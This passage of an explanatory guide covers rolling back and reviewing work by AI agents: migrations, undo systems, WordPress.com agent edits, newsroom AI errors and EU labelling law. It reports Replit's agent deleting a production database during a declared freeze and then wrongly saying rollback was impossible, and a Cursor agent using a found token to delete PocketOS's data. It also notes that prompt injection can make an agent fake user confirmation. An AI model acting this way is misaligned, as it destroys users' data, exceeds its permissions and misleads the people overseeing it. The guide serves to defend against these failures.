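CircleCI's newer data look better. In the second-quarter edition of *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), which covers March 2026, the median team's runs were up 7.7% from a year earlier on feature branches and unchanged on the main branch. The success rate on the main branch had recovered to 76.7%. CircleCI selected the data slightly differently for the two editions, but the gap between the branches seems to have narrowed while agents became more common. To find out whether agents cause a backlog, CircleCI would have to follow individual changes from first commit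 to release and compare teams that use agents heavily with similar teams that don't.

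## Rollback and what cannot be undone

Suppose the returns rule goes live on 1 October. On 4 October, an employee who answers complaints finds that the migration gave existing orders 14 days instead of 30. The owner wants to roll everything back, but engineers use "rollback" for several operations, and none of them undoes the whole change.

### Six kinds of reversal

| Reversal | What it restores | What it leaves behind |
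|---|---|---|
| Discarding a draft | Nothing, because the change never went live | Effects the agent had while working, such as reading a password |
| Switching off a feature flag | The old behaviour, often within seconds | The new code, and any data it wrote while the flag was on |
| Redeploying an earlier version | The old program on the production servers | The fault in the main branch, and the data |
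| Reverting code | The old code in the main branch | The faulty program in production until the next deployment, and the data |
| Restoring data | The database as it was at an earlier moment | Effects outside the database, and a gap where newer entries were |
| Compensation | An acceptable situation, though not the earlier one | The original effect |

Redeploying the old package takes minutes because the team still has it. But the fault remains in the main branch, so the next deployment brings it back, even if it's for an unrelated change. A revert fixes the main branch but doesn't help customers until the pipeline has built and installed the result. Teams therefore usually redeploy first and revert afterwards.

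None of the operations on code changes the database. Neon warns that if a team reverts an app's code but not its database, users can run into broken queries and mismatched data.

### Undoing the returns change after three days

The shop can stop most of the harm by switching off the flag. The old rule ignores the new column and adds 30 days to the order date, so customers with existing orders get the right answer again. Customers who have ordered since 1 October also get 30 days for now, which costs the shop some money but breaks no promise.

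The wrong deadlines are still in the orders table. A script can correct them by setting each existing order's deadline to its date plus 30 days, but only if the migration destroyed no data. If staff had granted some customers extra time and recorded it in a column called `extra_days`, and the agent's script had deleted that column as unnecessary, no script could recalculate those numbers.

A backup from 30 September contains the missing data, but the shop takes 2,000 orders a day, so restoring the whole database would erase about 6,000 orders from the past three days, including the record of who has paid. It is safer to restore the backup into a separate database and copy only the missing column back. The copy shouldn't overwrite any extensions staff have granted since the backup.

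For the email, the shop can only send a correction and offer a late return to everyone it wrongly refused. Its logs list those customers but not the ones who believed the 14-day deadline and never asked for a return, and some customers may already have given the coat away.

### A migration that keeps the old version usable

The shop could have avoided the problem with `extra_days` by spreading the change over several deployments, which first add the new column, then switch to it, and only later remove the old one:

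| Stage | Database | Program | Can the shop go back to the previous version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Gains an empty `return_deadline` column | Writes both columns but reads only `extra_days` | Yes, because the old program ignores the new column |
| Fill in | Gains deadlines for existing orders | No change | Yes |
| Switch | No change | Reads `return_deadline` but still writes both | Yes, because `extra_days` is still up to date |
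| Remove | Loses `extra_days` | Uses only `return_deadline` | Not to any version that needs `extra_days` |

The shop can wait several weeks before the last stage. If the deadlines turn out to be wrong before then, it can return to the earlier program without restoring a backup.

The new column must accept empty values at first, because the old program doesn't fill it in and otherwise couldn't save an order. Replit lists required fields without default values, renamed columns and new data types among the changes that need care. If the shop goes back to the original program for a week, that week's orders will have no `return_deadline`, so the shop has to run the fill-in script again before switching a second time.

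This method takes more deployments and reviews than a single script. An agent asked for the finished design may well put everything into one migration, so a reviewer should ask for the removal as a separate pull request.

### Acting first and undoing later

If reversal were always this easy, an agent could act immediately and let a person check afterwards. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for this in *GoEX*. They argue that people find it hard to predict what code will do but much easier to judge what it has done, just as one tests a cake by tasting it rather than by checking the recipe. They concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

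One of GoEX's two safeguards is undo. When an agent calls an online service, GoEX looks in a table for a call that reverses it. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake for each kind of call, which may be tolerable for a calendar entry but not for a customer's refund. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves.

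For databases, GoEX offers two methods:

- **Reversal.** The model writes both the change and a second command to undo it. GoEX tries the pair on a miniature database, which the model also designs. If the model has forgotten that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders, its miniature may leave out the orders too, and the test will pass.
- **Versioning.** GoEX makes the change inside a database transaction, a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all, and holds it open until the user accepts or rejects it. The database guarantees the undo, but other users may have to wait.

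The second method is more reliable because it is really staging.

The other safeguard, damage confinement, limits which services the agent can use. It is meant for actions that can't be undone, such as sending email. The prototype looks for a service's name in the user's request, so "send a Slack message" gives the agent access to the chat service Slack but not to the user's bank. This wouldn't protect the shop much, because the agent needs the mail system for the returns job.

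Patil and colleagues describe a design but give no measurements of how often undo worked. Their argument is strongest for work such as labelling issues, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and reverse, so reviewing the work beforehand would rarely be worth the effort. The result of the returns migration is also easier to judge than the script, but running the script on a test copy shows the same result without involving customers.

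### Transactions that span several tools

A database transaction can't include a help page or an email. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, which pairs each step of a long task with a compensating step. If step four fails, the program runs the compensating steps for three, two and one, in that order. In the returns change, if the help page failed to publish, the program would switch off the flag and then undo the migration. The email should come last because its compensating step is the weakest.

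Recent systems apply this idea to agents and differ in who chooses the compensation. In SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model writes the compensations when it plans the work, according to *POLAR* (2026). *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model has to find both the right operation and the right inputs, and can invent either. To reverse a mistaken $120 refund, for instance, the model would have to charge the same customer $120, and if it used the wrong order number, it would charge somebody else.

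*POLAR* also describes STRATUS, where an "Undo Agent" keeps a list of executed actions and a severity score determines whether to keep or reverse them. Such a score suits a server that starts producing errors, but the shop's wrong deadlines cause no errors, so the score might not change.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that have acted since. For example, if a second agent has already written to customers about their individual deadlines, undoing the first agent's migration makes those letters wrong.

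In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore try to minimise the need for compensation. Cordon keeps file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks everything together and either commits or discards it. Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In their example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and drafts a chat message from the summary. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message could leak the key.

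The researchers tested this on 45 risky tasks, such as sending out secrets or deleting many files at once. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as sandbox rules and output filters, stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to catch, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it handles other risks. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90% with and 87.5% without on one set, 100% both ways on the other), so it doesn't simply block everything.

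A system can also stop an action and ask a person whether to allow it. In the 45 risky tasks, Cordon asked for 45 approvals, and the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. A program approved every request, so the test doesn't show whether people would decide well.

In a separate test, scripts reproduced five kinds of failed agent work. The researchers undid each failure and checked whether the task could continue:

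| Method | Median time to undo | Median leftover file differences | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| `git restore` | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` | 12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` and `git clean` | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git failed mainly because it left untracked files behind. Deleting those files solved most cases, but ordinary Git commands didn't restore changed file permissions. Like the tests of YoloFS, these trials covered only local files.

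There is much less evidence about compensation for effects in the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* considered a benchmark of tool failures but couldn't use it to study side effects because its tasks only read data.

Even an outbox has to handle crashes. If the mail program stops after 5,000 of 12,000 messages and starts again from the beginning, 5,000 customers get the email twice. Cordon gives each outgoing action an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a system recognise a repeated request. After a crash, it resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves a record for someone to resolve.

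### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the production database on the ninth day. The database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but the agent ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty.

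The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had permission to change the live data. At the time, Replit apps used the same database for development and live use, which SaaStr says the team hadn't realised.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He got the data back. Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered it "manually", but Lemkin himself wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that Replit's rollback did work. The Stack also quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointing to a one-click restore of the whole project.

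A usable backup therefore existed, but Lemkin nearly gave up on it because he relied on the agent's account of the recovery options. If he had tried a restore before the incident, he would have known not to rely on that account.

A separate development database would have kept the deletion from reaching live records. Replit introduced one within days, at first as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit now says that its agent can't modify the production database and reads it only through a copy. When the user publishes the app, changes to the structure of the development database also go to production. Replit warns about any changes that could delete data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval.

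A user can still approve a harmful migration without testing it. The protection applies only to the database that Replit manages, so an app that connects to another provider's database may expose its live data if the agent can read the password.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credentials problem and responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

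The agent found a Railway access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete production volumes. The agent sent one deletion request, which took effect immediately. It later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact isn't good evidence of why it acted, but the assumption would fit the task the agent was doing.

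Crane says Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared too. He restored a three-month-old copy, and his customers began reconstructing their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

His post predates the recovery. According to Tom's Hardware, he announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups, and that the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used to restore the data.

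So the agent could reach the backups that PocketOS could restore by itself, but not Railway's off-site copies. Those copies may have saved the company, but Crane couldn't have planned on them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Eleven days before the incident, another customer had lost a volume in the same way. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

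Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but admits that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have stopped the agent. PocketOS's staging environment wasn't a sandbox, because it contained a credential that gave access to production.

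A delay before permanent deletion would have helped too. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and Railway extended this to the API a week after the incident (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). PocketOS noticed its loss quickly, so it could have cancelled the deletion. If the volume had been a rarely used archive, nobody might have noticed in time, because 24 April was a Friday and the 48 hours would have run out on Sunday.

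Railway also has its own agent, which stages destructive changes for the user to review. In May, a customer, danniel-porto, posted *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, but Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed both volume changes as "Discarded", so nothing had happened to the data. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reports that the agent deleted a disk with about 400 MB of production backups. Nobody in the thread confirms this, and the customer may have approved the change without understanding it.

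### When a team can rely on rollback

A team has to notice the fault while it still has a clean copy. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If the shop's migration deletes `extra_days` on 1 October and a customer complains about a lost extension on 11 October, every daily backup from before the migration is gone. A weekly backup remains, but it may be up to a week older than the migration, so it would lack any extensions staff granted in between. Comparing the number of extensions before and after the migration would reveal the loss the same day.

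The team also needs to practise restoring from a backup. It can load the latest backup into a separate database, start the shop's program on it and try returning a coat. This shows how long a restore takes and whether the backup includes everything the program needs. At PocketOS, a practice run would probably have shown that the newest independent copy was three months old.

At least one backup has to be beyond the reach of any permissions the agent could find, not just those someone gave it. The shop can store backups under a separate account and keep that account's password off every computer where an agent works. The agent's account may create backups but shouldn't be able to delete them.

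Rollback can't undo an effect that leaves the shop's systems, so the owner should send the email to customers only after the comparison of the old and new rules' decisions has shown no faults. Until then, the shop can respond to any fault in the code or the migration by rolling back, and it won't have to send customers a correction.

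## Documents and published content

A colleague who reviews the returns code can read its diff, run its tests and try to return a coat in the test environment, but someone reviewing the help page usually has only the page. The spreadsheets, PDFs, slides and articles that agents produce also lack much of what makes code reviewable.

### What a line diff misses

A line diff compares two text files and marks the lines that differ. This suits code, because code is plain text and the text determines what the program does. An Excel spreadsheet is a compressed package of several files, so Git normally reports only that the two versions differ.

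Suppose the owner keeps a spreadsheet that forecasts refunds and asks the agent to adapt it to the new return period. Cell D7 multiplies a month's 60,000 orders by the share that customers return, which is 8%. While working on the sheet, the agent replaces this formula with its current result:

| Cell D7 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | `=B7*C7` | `4800` |
| What the screen shows | 4,800 | 4,800 |

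Anyone who opens the two versions side by side sees the same number. The mistake surfaces in December, when the owner enters more orders and the forecast stays at 4,800. Comparing the formulas would reveal it at once, but not that a chart now covers half the table. For that, someone has to look at the sheet as it appears on the screen. Other changes need other displays:

| Change | What a line diff shows | What the reviewer needs |
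|---|---|---|
| A number in place of a formula | That the file differs | Old and new contents of each cell |
| A column cut off at the edge of a PDF | That the file differs | The page as a reader will see it |
| A different photo of the coat | That the file differs, or a new file name | Both photos side by side |
| A new sentence saying that returns are free | The sentence | The shop's actual policy |

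In the last row, the diff correctly shows the claim added to the help page, but the reviewer has to look elsewhere to find out whether it is true.

Content also has few automated tests. A program can find dead links, misspellings and images without descriptions. The shop could add a search for pages that still mention 30 days, but the correct help page mentions 30 days too, because older orders keep that period. A better test would compare each page with a statement of the policy, which a person would have to write and keep up to date.

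### Versioned files in StagedWorkspace

Agents usually search a parsed copy of a PDF or spreadsheet, which is text that another program has extracted from the file. The copy goes out of date as soon as the agent edits the original. An agent could look up the meaning of a column in one version of a workbook, edit a newer one, and hand over a file that doesn't match what it looked up. A reviewer who reads a preview made from the old copy would be checking an outdated version.

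Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *StagedWorkspace*, describe a system that ties the original files, the parsed copies and the review diff to known versions. It labels each parsed copy with the hash of the file it came from. In the paper's example, an agent changes cell B12 in `budget.xlsx`:

1. After the agent's edits, StagedWorkspace calculates the hash of every file and finds that only this one has changed.
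2. It marks the parsed copy of the workbook as stale. A search can still return the old value of B12, but with a warning.
3. A parser reads the new workbook, and its output replaces the stale copy. The other files keep their existing copies.
4. The review diff compares the workbook with the version from the start of the task.

StagedWorkspace compares text by line, spreadsheets by row and cell, and presentations by slide. It shows a preview of word-processing documents, and for formats it can't compare, it shows the file before and after. The cell comparison would expose the mistake in the refund forecast only if it shows formulas as well as results.

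Like YoloFS, which stages ordinary files, StagedWorkspace keeps a journal of proposed changes separate from the accepted files. Each entry includes a hash of the file version the agent started from. If a colleague's change to the same file has been accepted since then, the hashes don't match, and StagedWorkspace holds the agent's edit until someone reconciles the two. This is less disruptive than Terraform's approach of rejecting a saved plan after any change to the recorded infrastructure. Once someone accepts the edits, StagedWorkspace promotes them together. To roll back, it applies the reverse of each edit.

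Hua and colleagues also tested whether showing the diffs improves the work. They used 57 file-editing tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of jobs from consulting, investment banking and law. StagedWorkspace tracked changes in every run, but only half the runs let the agent see them before it submitted its files. A language model then graded each result against a list of criteria:

| Model | Score with diffs hidden | Score with diffs visible | Gain |
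|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.6 | 50.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9 | 49.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 48.1 | 51.9 | 3.8 |

(The first gain differs from the scores by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The paper gives no confidence interval or significance test for these gains. Its comparisons on 452 tasks from the same benchmark have margins of error of about 3 to 6 points. If scores vary about as much in both experiments, the margins on 57 tasks would be about 2.8 times as wide (the square root of 452/57), or roughly 9 to 17 points, and chance could explain all three gains. All three models improved, but they worked on the same tasks, so their results are not independent. With the diffs hidden, Nano also beat the larger Mini by 7.2 points, which suggests that the scores are noisy.

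The experiment also tested agents checking their own work, and no person saw the diffs. A diff can help an agent notice that it changed the wrong cell, but not that it misunderstood the returns policy, because the diff will then show exactly the edits it meant to make. An owner reviewing the same diff would know the policy but not what the agent was trying to do in cell D7. Hua and colleagues leave human review to future work, so the 8.5 points don't measure how many mistakes a person would catch.

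In another of their experiments, models answered 133 questions, most of them from a collection of about 697 US Treasury bulletins. The models scored 8.3 to 12.1 percentage points higher with both the original PDFs and searchable parsed copies than with only the originals. They scored 4.0 to 9.0 points higher with both than with only the parsed copies, but this difference was statistically clear for just one of the three models. Searchable text seems to have helped more than the original layout. People may differ from models, but a reviewer checking a long report would probably also want both, to find the relevant passage quickly and then see it as readers will.

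Four of the paper's six authors list an affiliation with the company Raycaster AI, and the maker of the parser supplied free credits.

### New pages and live edits on WordPress.com

Publishing systems had drafts long before AI agents, so they seem well prepared for review, but WordPress.com, a website hosting service, shows that this protection has limits. It had let agents read its customers' sites since October 2025, according to PPC Land's *WordPress.com write capabilities let AI agents edit your live site* (2026). On 20 March 2026 it began letting them write as well. The company's announcement, which Allen reposts in full in *Your AI agent can now create, edit, and manage content on WordPress.com*, lists 19 new operations for posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media.

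WordPress.com promises that an agent will describe each change and wait for the user's confirmation. New posts and pages start as drafts. Deleted posts, pages, comments and media go to the trash, where the user can recover them for 30 days. An edit to a published page, however, goes live immediately:

| What the agent does | What visitors see | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a page as a draft | Nothing | Discard the draft |
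| Edits a published page | The new text, at once | Restore an earlier version |
| Deletes a published page | No page, at once | Take it out of the trash within 30 days |
| Changes an image's caption | The new caption wherever the image appears, at once | Enter the old caption again |
| Deletes a category | No category, at once | None |

Suppose that on 20 September the owner asks the agent to prepare the help page for the new return period, which starts on 1 October. If the agent creates a new page, the owner gets a draft and can read it in the site's design. The owner notices that the draft wrongly says "14 days for all orders" before any customer sees it.

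But the shop already has a help page, which customers reach from every order confirmation. The natural request is therefore to edit that page. The agent sends something like this, in simplified form:

```json
{
  "action": "execute",
  "operation": "pages.update",
  "params": {
    "id": 27,
    "content": { "raw": "You can return any order within 14 days." },
    "user_confirmed": true
  }
}
```

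The new text is now live, eleven days early and wrong about existing orders. The owner confirmed the change, but probably based on a description such as "I'll update the returns page to the 14-day period", which hides the mistake just as the migration plan did. WordPress.com has the agent warn the user that the edit will be visible immediately, but the warning doesn't make anyone read the text.

A person who edits a published page in WordPress's own editor can preview the changes before publishing them. The *WordPress.com MCP tools reference* lists no way for an agent to hold a new version of a published page for review. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools.) The agent can change the page's status to draft, but this takes the existing page offline.

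The owner can work around this by asking for a separate draft with the new text, reviewing it, and pasting it into the live page on 1 October. If the agent does the pasting, the owner should compare the result with the draft, because a language model may reword a text while copying it.

### Who confirms the change

The agent itself fills in `user_confirmed`, the field in the request that indicates to WordPress.com whether the user agreed. WordPress.com's server doesn't receive the conversation, so it can't check whether the owner wrote "yes, publish it" or the agent mistook "looks good so far" for consent. A prompt injection, perhaps in a comment the agent was moderating, could make the agent fill in the field without asking anyone. The program that runs the agent may show its own permission prompt, but people tend to approve such prompts by reflex.

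The draft default is similarly easy to override. A request to create a page can set the status to "publish", and the page then goes live without ever being a draft. *WordPress MCP tools* (bethurban, 2026) documents a similar set of tools for WordPress VIP, a service for large websites. The description of the page-creation tool there includes a rule that agents should never publish a homepage without explicit instruction. This is good advice, but it only works if the agent follows it.

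User roles give firmer protection, because the server enforces them. An agent using a WordPress account with the standard Contributor role can draft posts but can't publish anything, even if it claims the user has consented. The role doesn't cover pages, so the agent would have to write the help text as a post and the owner would have to copy it to the page. The owner can also disable individual operations. Disabling page updates protects the existing help page, but the agent could still create and publish a new one.

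Some edits change more than the page the reviewer is looking at. WordPress VIP lets agents edit synced patterns, which are blocks of content shared by several pages. If a shop keeps "30-day returns" in such a block, one edit changes the footer, the product pages and the checkout. A reviewer needs a list of the affected pages and should look at more than one of them.

Restoring an old version is usually quick, but the number of saved versions may be limited. According to the guide to revisions from Jetpack, a WordPress plug-in made by the company behind WordPress.com, WordPress.com keeps 25 earlier versions of a page on its Free, Personal and Premium plans. A person may take years to make that many edits, but if an agent saves 30 small corrections in an afternoon, the last version a person wrote is no longer available. Owners of heavily edited sites should keep a separate copy of important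 pages before letting an agent work on them.

### Releasing several edits together

The return period appears in the footer, the checkout notice and a page of common questions, as well as on the help page. If the agent edits these one after another, a customer could read "14 days" at the checkout and "30 days" in the footer. WordPress.com's tools can schedule a new post for a later date, but each edit to an existing page is a separate live change.

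Sanity, another content-management system, handles this with its Content Releases feature. An editor creates a named release and adds new versions of several documents to it, while the live versions stay unchanged. Reviewers can preview the site with the whole release applied. The editor then publishes everything together or schedules the release for a certain time. Scheduling locks the documents in the release, so nobody can change the approved text without first canceling the schedule.

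On WordPress.com, the owner would approve four edits separately and see each result only on the live site. With a release, the owner can read all four in advance and see that the checkout notice contradicts the help page. The approval also covers the exact text that will go live, much as a saved Terraform plan fixes the actions Terraform will take.

A release can go out of date before it is published. If it contains a copy of the help page from 20 September and a colleague corrects a phone number on the live page on 25 September, publishing the release can bring the old number back. Someone should compare the release with the live pages again shortly before it goes out.

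A scheduled release also goes out whether or not the rest of the change is ready. Suppose the shop's comparison of the old and new rules reveals a fault on 30 September, and the engineers leave the feature flag off. At midnight the release still publishes four texts announcing a rule that isn't in force. The shop could avoid this by publishing the release in the same step that switches on the flag, or by having a person start both.

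### Why unpublishing is incomplete

Restoring the old help page changes what the shop's server sends from then on, but not the copies it has already sent. Browsers and delivery networks keep temporary copies, called caches, to make pages load faster. Search engines may quote the withdrawn text until they next visit the page, and web archives may keep it permanently. The shop can clear its own caches and ask a search engine to refresh an entry, but it can't change screenshots that customers have saved.

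Syndication spreads text faster. A partner site that republishes the shop's blog has its own copy and may not check for corrections. On WordPress.com, a request to create a post can include newsletter and social-media options, so publishing an announcement may also email it to every subscriber. The reviewer should check such a draft as carefully as an email, even if it looks like an ordinary blog post.

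The hardest part of undoing a published error is reaching the people who read it. If the help page wrongly gave the return period as "14 days for all orders" for three hours, the shop may be able to tell from its logs that 600 people loaded the page, but not which of them concluded that it was too late to return a coat. Those people remain misinformed if the shop restores the correct text without telling them. A visible correction at the top of the page, or a message to recent customers, is a form of compensation and works only for those who see it.

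Some of the harm from an error in published text happens when people read it, and a quick rollback can't undo that. This affects which changes need review. A spelling mistake does little harm, but a wrong price, a false accusation or incorrect safety advice may do most of its harm on the first day.

### Two newsrooms and the reviews they lacked

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, ten of which didn't exist. The list credited real authors with invented novels, including *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende. King Features, a syndication company, had supplied the supplement, which also appeared in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. The freelance writer who produced the list told 404 Media, a technology news site, that he had used AI and hadn't checked its output.

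Anyone who looked up the titles in a bookshop's catalogue would have found the problem after a few searches, and checking all 15 might have taken a quarter of an hour. The list needed a person assigned to verify it, but not a specialist or an elaborate display. Melissa Bell, the newspaper's chief executive, wrote afterwards that the supplement had run without review by the editorial team and without a notice that another company had produced it. The writer, the syndicator and the newspaper each handled the text, and each could assume that someone else had verified it.

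The newspaper removed the supplement from its electronic edition but couldn't remove it from the printed copies. By then, many more people had read about the list online than had seen it in the paper.

Politico, an American political news organisation, had a contract with its journalists' union that required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would significantly affect the journalists' work, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published live AI-written summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It later offered paying subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports on request. The union objected, and in late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract in both cases.

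Politico could have had an editor read each live summary before publication, which would have delayed it by a few minutes, but it skipped that review. The report tool's output was harder to review beforehand because the text didn't exist until a subscriber asked for it. According to the union, the tool would even write about the lobbying of groups that union members had made up, such as a league of left-handed plumbers.

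A company can review such a tool only in advance, by testing a sample of its answers. Editors could have submitted a few hundred requests, including absurd ones, and checked the answers against Politico's own reporting. The notice period in the contract would have given them time. This testing shows how often the tool is wrong, but it can't stop a particular wrong report from reaching a subscriber. If each report has to be right, a person has to read it before delivery, which makes the subscriber wait.

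Both organisations had editors and standards. At the *Sun-Times* the text came from a supplier, and at Politico, as the news site Nieman Lab reported, editors testified that newsroom standards shouldn't apply to the AI products. In both cases, readers saw the publisher's name on the text. A publisher can avoid this gap by requiring someone there to approve everything before it appears under its name, whoever or whatever wrote it.

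### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some publishers either to review AI text or to label it. Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers text that an AI system has generated or manipulated and that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Without that review, the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority, must disclose that the text is artificial. The same paragraph has separate rules for deepfakes.

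The act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, makes an exception for text that has undergone "human review or editorial control" if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication. Unreviewed AI text on these subjects can therefore still be published, but the publisher must disclose that it is AI-generated.

The act itself doesn't spell out how thorough the review has to be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), whose content the Commission approved on 20 July, offer an interpretation. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a law firm's summary, gives the main requirements:

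- The reviewer has to examine the substance of the text, including its facts.
- Superficial, purely formal or automated checks don't count.
- If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.
- The public must be able to identify who holds editorial responsibility.

By this standard, approval from an AI reviewer would never be enough. Approval from an editor who accepts thirty articles in a row without reading them would not be enough either, but it would be hard to prove from a log that the editor hadn't read them.

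The subject matter is broad but not unlimited. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, another law firm's summary, lists politics, public administration, justice, public health and consumer safety, along with cultural, financial and scientific developments that are open to public debate. Applied to the examples in this section, the guidelines seem to lead to these results for readers in the EU:

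| AI-written text | Public interest? | Label? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's returns page | Probably not, as it sets out one shop's terms | Probably not |
| The shop's warning that a coat is a fire hazard, straight from the agent | Yes, consumer safety | Yes |
| The same warning after an employee has checked the facts and the shop has taken responsibility | Yes | No |
| A live summary of a political debate that no editor has read | Yes | Yes |
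| An article that an agent substantially rewrote after the editor approved it | Yes, if the subject qualifies | Yes, until someone reviews it again |

The duty falls on organisations, not their individual employees. In the European Commission's example, a media outlet whose editors use AI to write about current events is the deployer. An organisation stays responsible when a freelancer operates the AI on its behalf and under its control. But a company that only distributes others' material, with no authority over the use of AI, isn't a deployer. If the invented book list had appeared in a European newspaper in September 2026, the duty to label it might have fallen on the syndicator rather than the newspaper. This assumes that a list of summer novels counts as a matter of public interest.

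The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signatories commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication. Media companies that sign may rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Newspapers therefore don't need to build a second system, although the *Sun-Times* supplement bypassed the editorial procedures that paper already had.

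PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* warns that publishers who break the rules risk a penalty of 3% of turnover. A publisher that relies on the exception should therefore be able to show who reviewed a text and which version they read. It could record a hash of the article when the editor signs off and compare it with a hash taken at publication. If an agent has shortened the headline or reworded a paragraph in between, the hashes will differ, and the publishing system can send the article back to the editor.
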